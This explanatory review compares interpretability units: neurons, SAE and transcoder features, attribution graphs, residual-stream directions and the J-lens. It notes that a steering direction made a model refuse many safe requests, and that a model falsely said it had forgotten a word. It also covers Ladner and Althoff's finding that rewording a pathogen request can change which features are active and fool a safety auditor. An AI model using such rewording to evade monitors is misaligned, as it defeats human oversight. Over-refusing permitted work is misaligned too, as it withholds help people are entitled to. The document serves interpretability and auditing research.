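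Suppose two neurons carry all the information about the subject's number. Keeping those two entries of h preserves the behaviour. But each neuron's output direction typically has nonzero values in nearly every coordinate of m, so the down-projection spreads the information over thousands of coordinates and mixes it with contributions from all the other active neurons. An analyst who measures after the down-projection then needs a large circuit to recover what the two neurons did. Unlike neurons, the coordinates of m do not form a privileged basis, so a poor result for them is little reason to reject neurons.

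The distribution of the scores fits this explanation. Neurons had more extreme scores than the other units, so it took fewer of them to produce the same effect. High-scoring neurons also appeared throughout the model, whereas the high-scoring coordinates of m clustered in the last two layers.

Measuring in the right place narrowed the gap, but neurons matched SAE features only when Arora and colleagues also replaced the method for scoring units. With the new method, RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each token position. The comparison even favoured the SAEs in one respect, because their circuits could include the whole reconstruction error as a single unit.

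### How RelP scores a neuron

Both scoring methods estimate how much the metric would change if a unit took its value from the other sentence of the pair. The older one, integrated gradients, averages gradients at points between the two values. It is the slower method that Marks and colleagues preferred for early layers. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which required ten backward passes, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

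RelP needs only one backward pass. It runs the model on an input as usual but computes the gradient through a simplified copy, in which several quantities stay fixed at their values for that input.

| Operation | Formula | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x_i / r, where r is the root mean square of x | holds r constant |
| SiLU | z σ(z) | holds σ(z) constant |
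| Attention | Σ_j A_ij v_j | holds the weights A_ij constant |
| Product inside the gated MLP | gate × second factor | halves the gradient |

The score of a unit v on a sentence x with counterpart x′ is then

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where m is now the metric, and the derivative comes from the simplified copy.

The SiLU function has a gradient of zero at z = −1.28, so a method that multiplies an input by its gradient gives the input no credit, even though the function outputs −0.28. RelP avoids this problem by simplifying the function to 0.22 × z at that point, which recovers the full −0.28.

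The halving rule prevents double counting. If the gate is 3 and the second factor is 2, their product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, and halving this gives the correct total of 6. Arora and colleagues show that with this rule, the total credit stays the same as it passes back through the layers.

Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to rank units, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model. RelP also works for units other than neurons. When they applied it to Llama 3.1 on the *MIB* benchmark, where the units are whole heads and MLP layers, it matched the best existing method on average. It improved the results for neurons and for the coordinates of MLP outputs and the residual stream, but it helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream. How concentrated a behaviour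 appears therefore depends partly on the ranking method, and a better way to rank SAE features could reopen the gap between them and neurons.

### How far the neuron result extends

Subject-verb agreement is a narrow test. In every template, the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and the held-out sentences follow the same templates as the training sentences. A list of 200 units is fairly long for such a simple distinction. Matching SAE features is also a modest achievement if those features are no better than plain coordinates, as *MIB* found on its own tasks.

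Within this task, though, the result is robust. Neurons still gave the smallest circuits when Arora and colleagues scored units on single sentences instead of pairs, and when they ablated units with zeros instead of averages. In two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open model family, neurons again gave far smaller circuits than MLP outputs did, close in size to those from SAE features. All of these models have gated MLPs, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have allowed models to represent more features while keeping activations sparse. If that is right, the finding may not hold for GPT-2, which has no gates.

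A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. In a 500-unit circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for the task. The highest-scoring neuron takes positive values on the English pronoun "it" and negative values on assorted Russian nouns and pronouns. This neuron clearly affects the model's choice of verb, but what it represents is hard to determine.

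The connections between neurons add to the difficulty. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built an automated system to group and describe the neurons.

The case studies broaden the evidence beyond grammar. In one, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one strong example for each of the ten digits. As a control, they looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which has no obvious use in base-ten addition, and found nothing far from chance. The last-digit neurons are therefore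 unlikely to be a chance result of searching many neurons.

But the search finds only properties that someone has thought to label. The neurons' automatic descriptions would not have revealed their role in addition. For example, the description of a neuron tied to answers ending in 7 mentions years in texts about US presidents. A second case study used prompts for the opposites of six words in nine languages. It found neurons for the language, the word and the property in question (such as temperature), but none for oppositeness in general.

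### Replacing the layer with a sparse imitation

Other researchers agree that MLP layers are the right target but want different units. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of an SAE feature before an MLP layer that represents Polish surnames. Suppose patching shows that it activates another feature after the layer. This holds for the sentence in the experiment, but we can't tell from it whether English surnames would also activate the second feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes has no effect. To find out, we would have to trace the connection through a very large number of neurons, because an SAE feature is usually a combination of many of them.

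A transcoder removes this obstacle by standing in for the whole layer. It has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

where λ controls how strongly the loss penalises activity. A transcoder is itself a key-value memory, with the rows of W_enc as keys and the columns of W_dec as values. It simply has many more of them than the original layer, and few are active at once.

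Connections between transcoders are easy to compute. Let feature i in one layer have activation z_i and decoder direction d_i, and let feature j in a later layer have encoder direction e_j. The direct contribution of i to j at the same token position is z_i (d_i · e_j). Only z_i depends on the text, so the connection strength d_i · e_j is the same for every input. If that strength is 0.4, feature i contributes 0.8 when its activation is 2 and nothing when it is inactive. The encoder direction also shows which tokens would activate a feature most strongly if nothing else had changed the stream. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could identify it as a feature for surnames, mainly Polish ones, without reading any examples.

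They also checked that transcoders are no harder to interpret than SAEs. They inspected 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs at preserving the model's predictions with few active features.

### Attribution graphs

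Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method so that one feature can write to several layers. In their cross-layer transcoder, the features a_k at layer k and the estimated MLP output ŷ_l at layer l are

a_k = JumpReLU(W_enc,k x_k) and ŷ_l = Σ_{k≤l} W_dec,k→l a_k

where x_k is the residual stream, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. This shortens explanations considerably. On a prompt that asks which country goes with Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps that consisted only of Copenhagen features activating more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

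The imitation is far from perfect. The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts on which the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

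To explain a specific answer, they therefore correct the imitation for each prompt. They add the exact difference between every MLP output and its estimate, and they hold the attention patterns and the divisors in normalisation at the values from the model's own run. The corrected version matches the model's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt. From it, they draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens. An edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

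A_s→t = a_s w_s→t

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_s→t adds up all the linear paths from s to t through the residual stream and the OV circuits of the heads.

When attention patterns are held fixed, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. For example, edges of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.4 give an input of 1.3. If the patterns could change, a feature could also influence a later one by changing where a head attends. The softmax makes that influence nonlinear, so the sum would no longer be exact.

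But the graph shows only what information the heads moved, not why they moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Four months later, Kamath and colleagues added explanations of attention scores to these graphs. RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues have the same limitation.

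Error nodes can hide the explanation as well. They have no incoming edges because nothing in the graph accounts for them. When the model refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

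Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer transcoders on every measure, and that both clearly outperformed neurons. Arora and colleagues object that the neuron baseline kept neurons with high activations rather than high attribution scores, and that a neuron with a moderate activation can still have a large effect. The objection is fair, but they compared neurons only with SAE features in their benchmark. Neither paper compares cross-layer features with the full set of neurons in the same model using the same attribution method.

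A cross-layer transcoder also takes a lot of computation to train, while neurons are available in every model at every stage of its training. Researchers outside Anthropic can now avoid some of the work of building their own tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open models, and researchers from five organisations have published replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia.

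### The Dallas question with features and with neurons

Researchers in both camps have analysed how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised the answer, or it could first compute "Texas" and then "Austin".

| | Cross-layer features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Lindsey and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
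| Units in the whole model | 30 million features | about 459,000 neurons |
| Choice of units | researchers grouped related features by hand | researchers picked 23 of 257 high-scoring neurons and grouped them by hand |
| Intervention | a negative multiple of a group's activations | a multiple between −4 and 4 of a group's activations |
| Reported effects | on other groups and on the answer | on the answer |

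Using features, Lindsey and colleagues found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. Both paths lead to a group that promotes "Austin". There is also a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the capital-promoting group hardly changed, as the graph predicted. They then inhibited the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because changing only the state was enough to change the capital.

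Arora and colleagues sorted their neurons into six groups that match those of Lindsey and colleagues: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Intervening on any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made it name the capitals of other states. They also scaled the activation of one "say a capital" neuron up or down on all 50 questions in their dataset. In most cases, this alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

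So a model's own neurons can support much the same account as 30 million learned features, but the neuron groups are less precise. According to the automatic descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words that end in "un". The order of the steps also has less support, because Arora and colleagues report how each group affected the answer, but not whether suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group.

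The closest neuron-level equivalent to the California experiment is in *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post that reports about 20 hours of work on Gemma 2 2B. The post describes most neurons as dense and impossible to interpret on inspection, but ranking them by their estimated effect on the answer revealed a few with clearer patterns. Transferring the difference in a single neuron's activation from a prompt that leads to "Sacramento" into one that leads to "Austin" raised the probability of "Sacramento" from almost zero to 15.4%. This is weak evidence because the post covers one small model and few prompts, but it suggests that individual neurons can encode part of the distinction between states.

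### Does the imitation work the way the model does?

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs without computing them the way the layer does. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested for it by making the same change in the model and in its corrected imitation and comparing the effects. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). The discrepancies grew over later layers, and were greater in size than in direction, so graphs seem more reliable for short connections than for long ones. Larger dictionaries did not solve the problem and in some respects made it worse. In a separate test, one feature's influence on another in the graph predicted reasonably well how much removing the first would change the second, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

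The cross-layer design also risks hiding part of the model's mechanism. In the Copenhagen example, the graph from per-layer transcoders contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer graph does not show this. If the model really does use this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is simpler and easier to read because it leaves those steps out.

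Attribution graphs omit inactive features by default, but these can matter. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in which familiar names suppress features for "can't answer", so explaining why the model answers requires knowing why those features are inactive. Learned features can also be too narrow. Across twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

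*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) raises the more fundamental objection that researchers test SAEs and transcoders on ordinary text, when a safety auditor needs them to work on text chosen to mislead. In the paper's example, an auditor reads the active features of a request and sees that it concerns growing a pathogen. After a small rewording, the dominant features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

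They tested this on five small open models by rewording sentences and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set. If the two sets share 10 features, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the average index for transcoders was 0.79 in GPT-2 and 0.64 in Llama 3.2 1B, or about 18 and 16 shared features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the index fell to 0.54 and 0.35, or about 14 and 10 shared features. Their most striking result, a loss of 95%, comes from the worst layer of an SAE for GPT-2. The transcoders were less fragile than this figure suggests, but an auditor could hardly rely on a list of features that changes by half when a sentence is rephrased, as it did in Llama.

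These changes do not by themselves show that the imitations are unfaithful, since the model may also process the reworded sentence differently. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this, and report that replacing a single word changed the model's own next-token prediction in 21% of cases in their GPT-2 experiments. They therefore propose a second test that compares the transcoder directly with the layer it imitates. For a set H of possible inputs to the layer, they ask for the smallest δ such that

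‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖_∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

where the norm is the largest difference in any coordinate. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on δ, and a program that reasons about the entire set at once gives an upper bound. No experiment on individual sentences can provide such a guarantee.

In GPT-2, the gaps were substantial in every layer, and larger in later layers and for transcoders. This result is harder to interpret because H contains all the points between the activations of the reworded sentences, including vectors that real sentences may never produce. Also, δ measures an absolute difference, so if activations are larger in later layers, some of the increase may reflect their scale. However, the lower bound rose with depth as well as the upper bound, so the increase can't be explained merely by the proof method becoming less precise.

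Ladner and Althoff also tried to fix the problem by penalising the imitation's error over the whole set during training. For an SAE in the middle of GPT-2, this reduced the upper bound by about 90% and left an average of only 14 active features. But they could still guarantee survival under a rewording for only two or three of the top 20 features. They attribute this to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

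The per-prompt correction used by Ameisen and colleagues partly answers the critique, because it removes the difference between the imitation and the model on the prompt being studied. Ladner and Althoff reply that correcting for each input partly defeats the aim of finding a mechanism that holds across inputs. Interventions are a better defence. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California", they changed Claude's own activations and observed its answer, so their conclusion does not depend on perfect reconstruction. The critique is more damaging to uses that only read the active features, as the auditor in the example does.

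Neurons are part of the model, so they avoid the approximation error, but they may be just as sensitive to wording. Ladner and Althoff's main comparison covers only SAEs and transcoders. Repeating it with each model's 20 most active neurons would help show how much of the instability comes from the approximation and how much from the model itself.

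## The case for directions in the residual stream

Heads and MLP layers influence later layers only through the residual stream. By the end of the sixth block of GPT-2 small, 72 heads and 18,432 neurons have written to it, and everything they pass on to the second half of the model is in one vector of 768 numbers at each token position. Researchers who study the stream directly argue that reading this vector is easier than tracking everything that wrote to it. If a concept corresponds to a direction d, they can detect it by computing d · r, where r is the stream vector, without knowing which components put it there. They can also steer the model by replacing r with r + αd, where α sets the strength of the change, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

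### Why Anthropic chose the middle layer

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so training took less compute. They expected the middle layer to contain interesting, abstract features. They also hoped to avoid some of the effects of cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers.

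Suppose MLP layer 5 writes 60% of a feature and MLP layer 6 writes the other 40%. An SAE trained on either layer's output captures only part of the feature, while the residual stream after layer 6 contains all of it. But if layer 9 also contributes, an SAE placed after layer 6 misses that layer's contribution. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of site solves only half of the problem.

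The largest sparse autoencoder (SAE) in "Scaling Monosemanticity" had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many of the features were abstract. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

The features were also useful for steering. In one test, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it answered that it had, although its architecture makes forgetting impossible. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflict was active. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its maximum value, the model instead gave the word and answered that it could not really forget it.

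A simpler way to get a direction is to take the stream's activity on a few examples of a concept and subtract its activity on counterexamples. Templeton and colleagues tried this with the same examples they had used to find their features. They could not interpret any of the directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. But they had only a handful of examples for each concept, so larger datasets might have given better directions.

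### Which sites newer SAE collections cover

Research groups that publish SAEs for open models now usually cover every layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare several of these collections with their own, which covers Alibaba's Qwen3 models. (They are a different team from the one that built Lorsa.)

| Collection | Models | Sites | Features per dictionary |
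|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs; also transcoders | 16,000 to 256,000 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | residual stream | 32,000 to 80,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | instruction-tuned Qwen3 | residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs | 16,000 or 65,000 |

All three cover the residual stream, and Qwen-Scope covers only that. He and colleagues added the other two sites to cover more of the model's internal representations. For Qwen3-8B, the largest of their three models, they have so far trained SAEs only on the residual stream in the first nine layers.

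### Two ways to judge a reconstruction

With SAEs at three sites in the same model, He and colleagues could compare how well each site lends itself to this method. They used two measures. The fraction of variance explained compares the SAE's error with that of a baseline that always predicts the average activation x̄:

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The second measure, delta loss, shows how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the original activation x:

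delta loss = loss with x̂ − loss with x

A perfect SAE would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. In Qwen3-4B, with dictionaries of 16,000 features and a target of 80 active per token, the two measures ranked the sites differently.

| Site in Qwen3-4B | Variance explained | Recovery of the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | high | better |
| Attention output | high | worse |
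| MLP output | notably lower in the middle layers | better |

In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, recovery was again worst at attention outputs, but the SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance at all three sites. The weakness at middle MLP outputs may therefore not be general.

The measures can disagree because variance explained weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers read only the second. An SAE that reproduces the first coordinate and replaces the second with its average explains 90% of the variance but removes all the information that later layers use. An SAE that reproduces the second coordinate and replaces the first with its average keeps all of that information but explains only 10% of the variance.

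Something similar may happen at attention outputs. He et al. suggest that these outputs depend more on relations between tokens, so small errors do more harm, but they did not test this explanation.

The sites also differ in how much of the model an SAE replaces. An SAE on an MLP output replaces one term of the sum that makes up the residual stream and leaves the rest intact. Suppose the MLP output has a variance of 1 and the whole stream a variance of 20. An SAE that explains 60% of the MLP output's variance leaves an error of 0.4, while one that explains 95% of the stream's variance leaves an error of 1. The MLP reconstruction looks worse but disturbs the model less. Restoring the loss equally well is therefore harder with an SAE on the stream, and an SAE that achieves it is evidence in favour of the residual site.

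Results also varied by layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the residual stream recovered most of the model's performance in the first two layers, much less in the next few, and gradually more after that. Good recovery in the earliest layers is weak evidence that they are worth studying, because the stream there may contain little more than simple local features.

In a steering experiment, He and colleagues searched the residual stream for a feature that makes the model refuse requests. They considered only the first 80% of the layers, because a direction near the output might affect just the wording of a refusal. In Qwen3-4B, adding the chosen feature raised refusals of unsafe requests in the XSTest dataset from 69% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of safe ones from 3% to 52%. Adding a random feature reduced refusals of unsafe requests to 2%, so the effect depends on which direction is added.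 But the chosen direction seems to promote refusal in general rather than help the model recognise danger.

### Directions for words the model could say

To find out what an SAE feature means, researchers usually look at the texts that activate it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the model's vocabulary instead. For each token, they look for the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

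Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, uses a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. It describes how a small change in each coordinate of the stream at layer ℓ and position t changes each coordinate of the final stream vector at the same or a later position t′. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U gives a matrix whose rows are directions in the stream, one for each token in the vocabulary. To read an activation h, they compute

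lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

and list the tokens with the highest scores. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. The two agree in the last several layers, but the J-lens also gives meaningful words at earlier depths.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions overlap and may span the entire stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Under this definition, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

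Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model output 8, and the J-lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, coordinates of 3 and 0.5 would become 0.5 and 3. After the swap, the model output 6.

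Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it retrieves the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked simply because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8".

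Another experiment is more relevant to the choice of unit. For 90 questions, the researchers found a direction for the intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space, typically 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, while swapping only the remainder did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers.

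A small share of the variance had most of the effect on the answer, as in the example with two coordinates. This is a problem for SAEs, because their training rewards them for reproducing variance and may give little weight to the part that matters most for reasoning. Still, Gurnee and colleagues found some SAE features that align closely with the J-space. At some layers, the next MLP amplified these features even more than it amplified the J-lens directions.

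The same direction can serve several computations. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction made the model give the capital, language or continent of China, depending on the question. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The swap failed especially often for number words, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the J-lens has the wrong directions for them.

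The J-space also leaves out much of what a model does. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in a task about a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions.

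### How deep to look

Gurnee and colleagues rescale each model's depth to run from 0 to 100. The J-space behaves as described above between about 38 and 92. Before that range, the J-lens mostly returns noise. In the last few layers, it shows the token the model is about to produce.

The noise in the first third of the layers could mean that the J-lens fails there, rather than that those layers lack such concepts. An experiment tested this by replacing a country's name in the input with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measuring the activations without the J-lens. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38 onwards, they switched sharply from one country to the other. This supports the idea that something in the model changes at that depth, although it doesn't rule out earlier concepts that the J-lens fails to detect.

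Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary followed several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and is not an independent replication.

The layer that Templeton and colleagues chose in 2024, at a depth of 50, would fall within this band if Claude 3 Sonnet were organised in the same way. But a researcher who studies only one layer can miss the order of a computation. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, all three results, 21, 42 and 49, became more prominent together in the early part of the band. They separated only at a depth of around 71, where 21 came first, followed by 42 about eight points later and 49 in the final layers. This supports covering every layer, at least for multi-step reasoning.

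### No natural set of directions

The residual stream has no privileged basis, so the architecture doesn't provide a list of directions to inspect the way it provides a list of neurons. Researchers have to choose a criterion for finding directions, such as sparsity for SAEs or the effect on future words for the J-lens, and different criteria give different directions.

Directions in the residual stream do not depend on which coordinates we use. If we rotate the stream and adjust the surrounding matrices to match, the J-lens directions rotate with it and give the same list of words. We also compute the J-lens from the model's own weights and activations, without a second network. However, it only has directions for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all.

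### Knowing what but not how

A direction may show that the model represents Texas without showing how it got from "Dallas" to "Texas". The stream contains only the sum of what earlier components wrote. If the stream's value along a direction is 3, one neuron may have contributed all of it, or thirty neurons may have contributed 0.1 each.

Like the logits, d · r splits into contributions from the earlier components, and the largest contributions show which components wrote the concept. To explain why those components wrote it, researchers have to return to attention scores, neurons or transcoders.

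Directions can help researchers decide which attention heads to study. Gurnee and colleagues searched the weights for heads that copy J-lens directions strongly and accurately from one position to another, then removed the top 1% of heads in the intermediate layers by this measure. They tested the effect by inserting a concept into the residual stream and asking the model whether it detected an implanted thought. Removing the heads cut the rate at which the model named the concept from 54% to 9%, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. The heads' role is fairly specific, since removing them changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

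### Features that split, merge or go missing

SAE features can also change with the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, a single feature for countries in a small dictionary may become separate features for European and Asian countries in a larger one. This matters for safety research because, as Templeton and colleagues warn, conclusions about features for dishonesty could depend on how the dictionary divides the concept.

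Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific feature takes over part of the role of a more general one. Suppose an activation for "France" is c + p, where c is a direction for countries in general, p is a direction for France in particular, and the two are at right angles with length 1. An SAE can represent this with two features, each with activation 1, for a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature of length 1 along c + p gives an equally good reconstruction with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, so training favours the single feature. The general country feature then stays inactive on "France", and someone who uses it to find mentions of countries will miss mentions of France.

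Larger dictionaries may make splitting and absorption worse. He and colleagues compared SAEs with the same number of active features on the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, and the larger dictionary recovered the model's performance less consistently. They suggest splitting and absorption as possible reasons but did not measure either.

Dictionaries are also incomplete. Those trained by Templeton and colleagues left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Making them larger brought diminishing returns, because many of the new features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

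| Features in the dictionary | Share never active | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| about 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| about 34 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

Templeton and colleagues thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They estimated that finding them all with these methods would take much more computation than training the model.

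Incompleteness, like sensitivity to wording, is a bigger problem for audits than for interventions. An auditor can't conclude from an inactive feature that the model isn't representing a concept, because the concept may be in the unexplained error, or a more specific feature may have absorbed it.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some concepts may not fit on a single direction at all. Imagine that a model arranges the days of the week on a circle, with day k at

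(cos(360° × k / 7), sin(360° × k / 7))

and k = 0 for Monday. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A direction that reads only the first coordinate can't tell them apart. Reading both coordinates identifies each day, and moving three days ahead simply means rotating the point by 3 × 360° / 7, or about 154°.

An SAE could give each day of the week its own feature. A list of these features would be easy to read, but it would not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, and a model that adds days by rotation depends on that order. Templeton and colleagues considered multidimensional features quite plausible, even though they based their method on single directions.

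Researchers can instead look for small subspaces of the residual stream, rather than single directions. The stream is still a sensible place to look, since the circle lies entirely within it, but they also have to determine how many dimensions each feature occupies.

### Words and the roles they fill

A list of active concepts doesn't show how they relate to each other. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" as the sum of one direction for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have exactly the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that models avoid this by combining each word with its role. They call the words fillers and represent a whole sentence as

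W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where f_i is the vector of a filler, r_i is the vector of its role, and W and b turn the result into a vector of the right size. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a matrix.

Take cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), with subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, with rows for the animals and columns for the roles, the two sentences become

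| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| "Cats chase dogs": cats | 1 | 0 |
| "Cats chase dogs": dogs | 0 | 1 |
| "Dogs chase cats": cats | 0 | 1 |
| "Dogs chase cats": dogs | 1 | 0 |

The word vectors sum to (1, 1) for both sentences, but the matrices differ. Multiplying each matrix by the subject vector gives the matrix's first column, which is (1, 0) for the first sentence and (0, 1) for the second. A model can therefore recover the subject with a linear operation.

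To test whether real networks work like this, McCoy and colleagues fit the formula to a network's own representations, insert the resulting vectors in their place, and check whether the network still gives the same output. They report close approximations in seven language models, and studied one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in more detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could also edit the representations. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, and the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. In the formula, this edit adds

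W(f_clever ⊗ (r_object adjective − r_subject adjective))

to the vector.

Defenders of single directions can reply that this edit is itself a direction, and that "cats as subject" could simply be a different feature from "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues consider this unlikely because a model would have to learn a separate direction for every combination of word and role. With 10,000 words and 20 roles, it would need 200,000 directions, whereas under their account it would need only 10,020 vectors and a rule for combining them.

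New pairs help to distinguish the two accounts, because the formula could not predict them if the directions for different pairs were unrelated. McCoy and colleagues fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" appeared but was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This is good evidence that the directions are systematically related, which a list of separate SAE features would not reveal. But researchers using this method must propose the fillers and roles in advance. SAEs don't require this, so Templeton and colleagues could come across the feature for internal conflict without looking for it.

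## The case for decomposing the weights, or training sparse ones

Researchers train SAEs and transcoders on a model's activations. The weights determine how the model computes those activations, so some researchers argue that we should decompose the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a method from the interpretability company Goodfire. They reject neurons, heads and whole layers as units because these don't always correspond to a single interpretable computation.

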